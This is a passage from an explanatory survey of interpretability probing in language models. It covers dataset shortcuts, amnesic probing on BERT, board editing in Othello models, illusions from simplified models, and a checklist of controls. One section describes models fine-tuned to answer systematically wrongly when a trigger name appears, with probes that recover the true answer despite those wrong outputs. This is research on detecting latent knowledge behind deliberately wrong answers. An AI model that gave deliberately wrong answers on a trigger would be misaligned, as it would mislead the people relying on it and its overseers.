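If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when a collection of emails is left out of the training data, its retention (the fraction of the weight that remains) is 0.1, and the feature probably identifies emails rather than attacks. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Several standard remedies, including giving some training examples more weight, didn't close the gap.

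David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets and five probe designs. AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, and the results depended mainly on which dataset was left out. A test on a single new dataset can therefore be very misleading.

Some probes reverse their rankings when the inputs shift. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on versions containing "not". In layers 4 to 10, the AUC was close to 0, meaning the probes scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. They had probably learned whether the things named in a sentence belong together, which adding "not" doesn't change. Probes on the middle layers worked on statements both with and without "not".

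A probe can also transfer poorly even when the model has a general signal for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lie had an AUC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. But a single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so there was a common direction that training on one kind had not found. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also cites evidence that training on varied datasets improves transfer.

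### Probes that carried over

The most encouraging results come from a more controlled shift. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one task, the model had to judge whether sums were correct. For Bob, it was supposed to accept a sum if the first digit of the total was one too high, as in 21 + 34 = 65.

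The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's easiest questions, then tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor came from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, with an average AUC of 0.53. The ceiling came from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, with an average of 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, an AUC of about 0.79. Performance varied between tasks, from 92% of the gap on a sentiment task to 40% on science questions.

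Mallen and colleagues chose the layer without looking at Bob's questions. They took the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on familiar inputs, and this layer was usually near the middle of the network. In many probe studies, researchers choose the layer using the shifted data, which gives the probe an advantage that this method avoids.

The result is consistent with the failures on new datasets, because each probe here was tested on the same task with nearly the same wording, and only the name and the difficulty changed. The fine-tuning also made small changes to models that already had the relevant knowledge. A model that had learned wrong answers from the start might not store the right ones in the same form, or at all.

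The design also separates the correct answer from the answer the model will give. The two are the same in Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on those prompts could learn to predict either. On Bob's prompts, where they differ, the probes mostly predicted the correct answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in models that follow an instruction about what to answer. If the truth and the instructed answer always match in the training data, held-out examples can't show which one the probe has learned. The paper recommends testing on cases where they differ.

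### Removing information

Even a probe that passes all the tests above shows only that information can be decoded from the network's internal representations. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers can remove it and see whether the output changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the direction it relied on. If w is that direction, with length 1, the new hidden state is

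h′ = h − (w·h)w.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so the researchers repeated the process until a linear probe did no better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered state to BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT predicted the right word.

Deleting anything from a hidden state can do damage. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions:

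| Property | Directions deleted (of 768) | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction, property deleted | Word prediction, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
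| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Part of speech clearly matters, because deleting information about it harmed BERT's predictions far more than deleting random directions. A probe could also find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the deletion changed BERT's predictions.

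The fall in accuracy to 7.1% is weaker evidence that the model uses grammatical roles than it appears, because the procedure deleted nearly the whole hidden state and random deletion lowered accuracy almost as much. When Elazar and colleagues gave the grammatical roles back to the model and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also removed other useful information.

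In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 57.5%. Deleting information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word. The finding that deletion does no harm applies to one layer and one task.

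Deletion may also have no effect because earlier layers have already used the information, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries. The network may also use a nonlinear form of the information, which remains because the method removes only what a linear probe can find. The safest conclusion from a null result is that this part of the network doesn't need the linear form of the information for this task.

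### Editing the board in Othello

Researchers can also change information instead of deleting it, and check whether the output changes to match. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap and flip at least one opposing disc. The model never saw a board or any rules, but after training on 20 million random games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% for a model trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

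A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the model. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered the hidden states until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then had the model generate its next move.

Each test compared the model's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the edited board. Both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included counted as mistakes. The model averaged 2.68 mistakes without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 tests, which used edited boards that could never occur in a legal game, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never encountered move lists that led to such boards, yet it almost always applied the rules to them correctly.

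When the researchers changed only one layer, the next layer could restore the original disc because it also used unedited hidden states from earlier moves. They therefore had to repeat the edit through the later layers. Someone who edited one layer and saw little effect might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use its internal board.

A probe's accuracy can also depend on how its labels are defined. Li and colleagues found that linear probes did badly and concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried different labels on the same model. Linear probes reached at most 75% accuracy with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", but 99.6% with "mine", "yours" and "empty".

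The reason is that the player to move alternates, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse direction every turn, which a fixed probe cannot do. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of the discs on the rest would score about 76%, close to the 75% the researchers found. The model did store the board linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" rather than the black and white that the first probes looked for.

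Nanda and colleagues could then edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector at each layer, which reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found that late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable, which suggests that it can also find legal moves in these positions without using the full board.

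*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found information about the board in seven types of language model trained on Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) cites similar results for chess.

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a chosen direction can produce the expected output by activating a route through the network that is normally inactive. They called this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition also rules out explanations that nobody would call illusory, and that the examples came from the way Makelov's team trained and tested its method. The Othello edits are fairly safe from Makelov's objection because they correctly changed the model's whole set of legal moves in many positions, which is stronger evidence than only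 switching one answer to another.

### Simplified pictures of a network

Researchers often simplify hidden states before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the directions in which the states vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified version still describes the network on new inputs.

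Researchers trained small transformers to match brackets. After "( [ ]", for instance, the next closing bracket must be ")". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the second layer attends to, and ran the network with the simplified vectors.

On familiar bracket patterns, a simplified version of the network that kept only four of its 32 dimensions made almost the same predictions as the full network. On unfamiliar patterns, the full network remained nearly perfect, but the simplified version often gave different predictions. Anyone who studied only the four dimensions would have concluded that the full network generalised badly.

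Another simplification, which made the layer attend only to the bracket it ranked highest, had the opposite effect. It matched the network well on new patterns, but on brackets nested more deeply than in training it was slightly more accurate than the network, which scored about 75%. So a simplified version can make a network look better or worse than it is, and a version that matches the network on one kind of unfamiliar input may not match it on another.

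Larger models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go showed the same problem. When the next character belonged to a name used earlier in the code, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. The head appeared to copy such names, which requires precise information about them.

Activations can vary little along a direction across the training data even when that direction is essential for unfamiliar inputs. A method that keeps only the directions with the most variation will discard it without visible loss on familiar data. Comparing two networks by their hidden states carries a similar risk. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* found that networks with similar representations don't always make similar predictions.

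### A checklist of controls

No single control covers every doubt, and few studies apply them all. These are the main ones:

| Doubt | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised its labels | Random labels that preserve likely shortcuts | The probe predicts the random labels almost as well |
| Training the network contributed nothing | The same probe on the untrained network | The two scores are close |
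| The question gives the result away | A probe on another model's hidden states | The other model's states work as well |
| The visible answer gives the result away | A classifier using the text and output probabilities, trained on the same labels | Adding hidden states barely helps |
| The probe learned a different property | Test cases where the two properties disagree | The probe follows the wrong one |
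| The probe works on only one kind of data | Leave out each dataset in turn, and choose the layer without using it | The score falls below output probability |
| The network doesn't use the information | Delete or edit it, with random directions as a comparison | The output changes no more than with random directions |
| A simplified picture is wrong on new inputs | Run the simplified network on those inputs | Its predictions differ from the original's |
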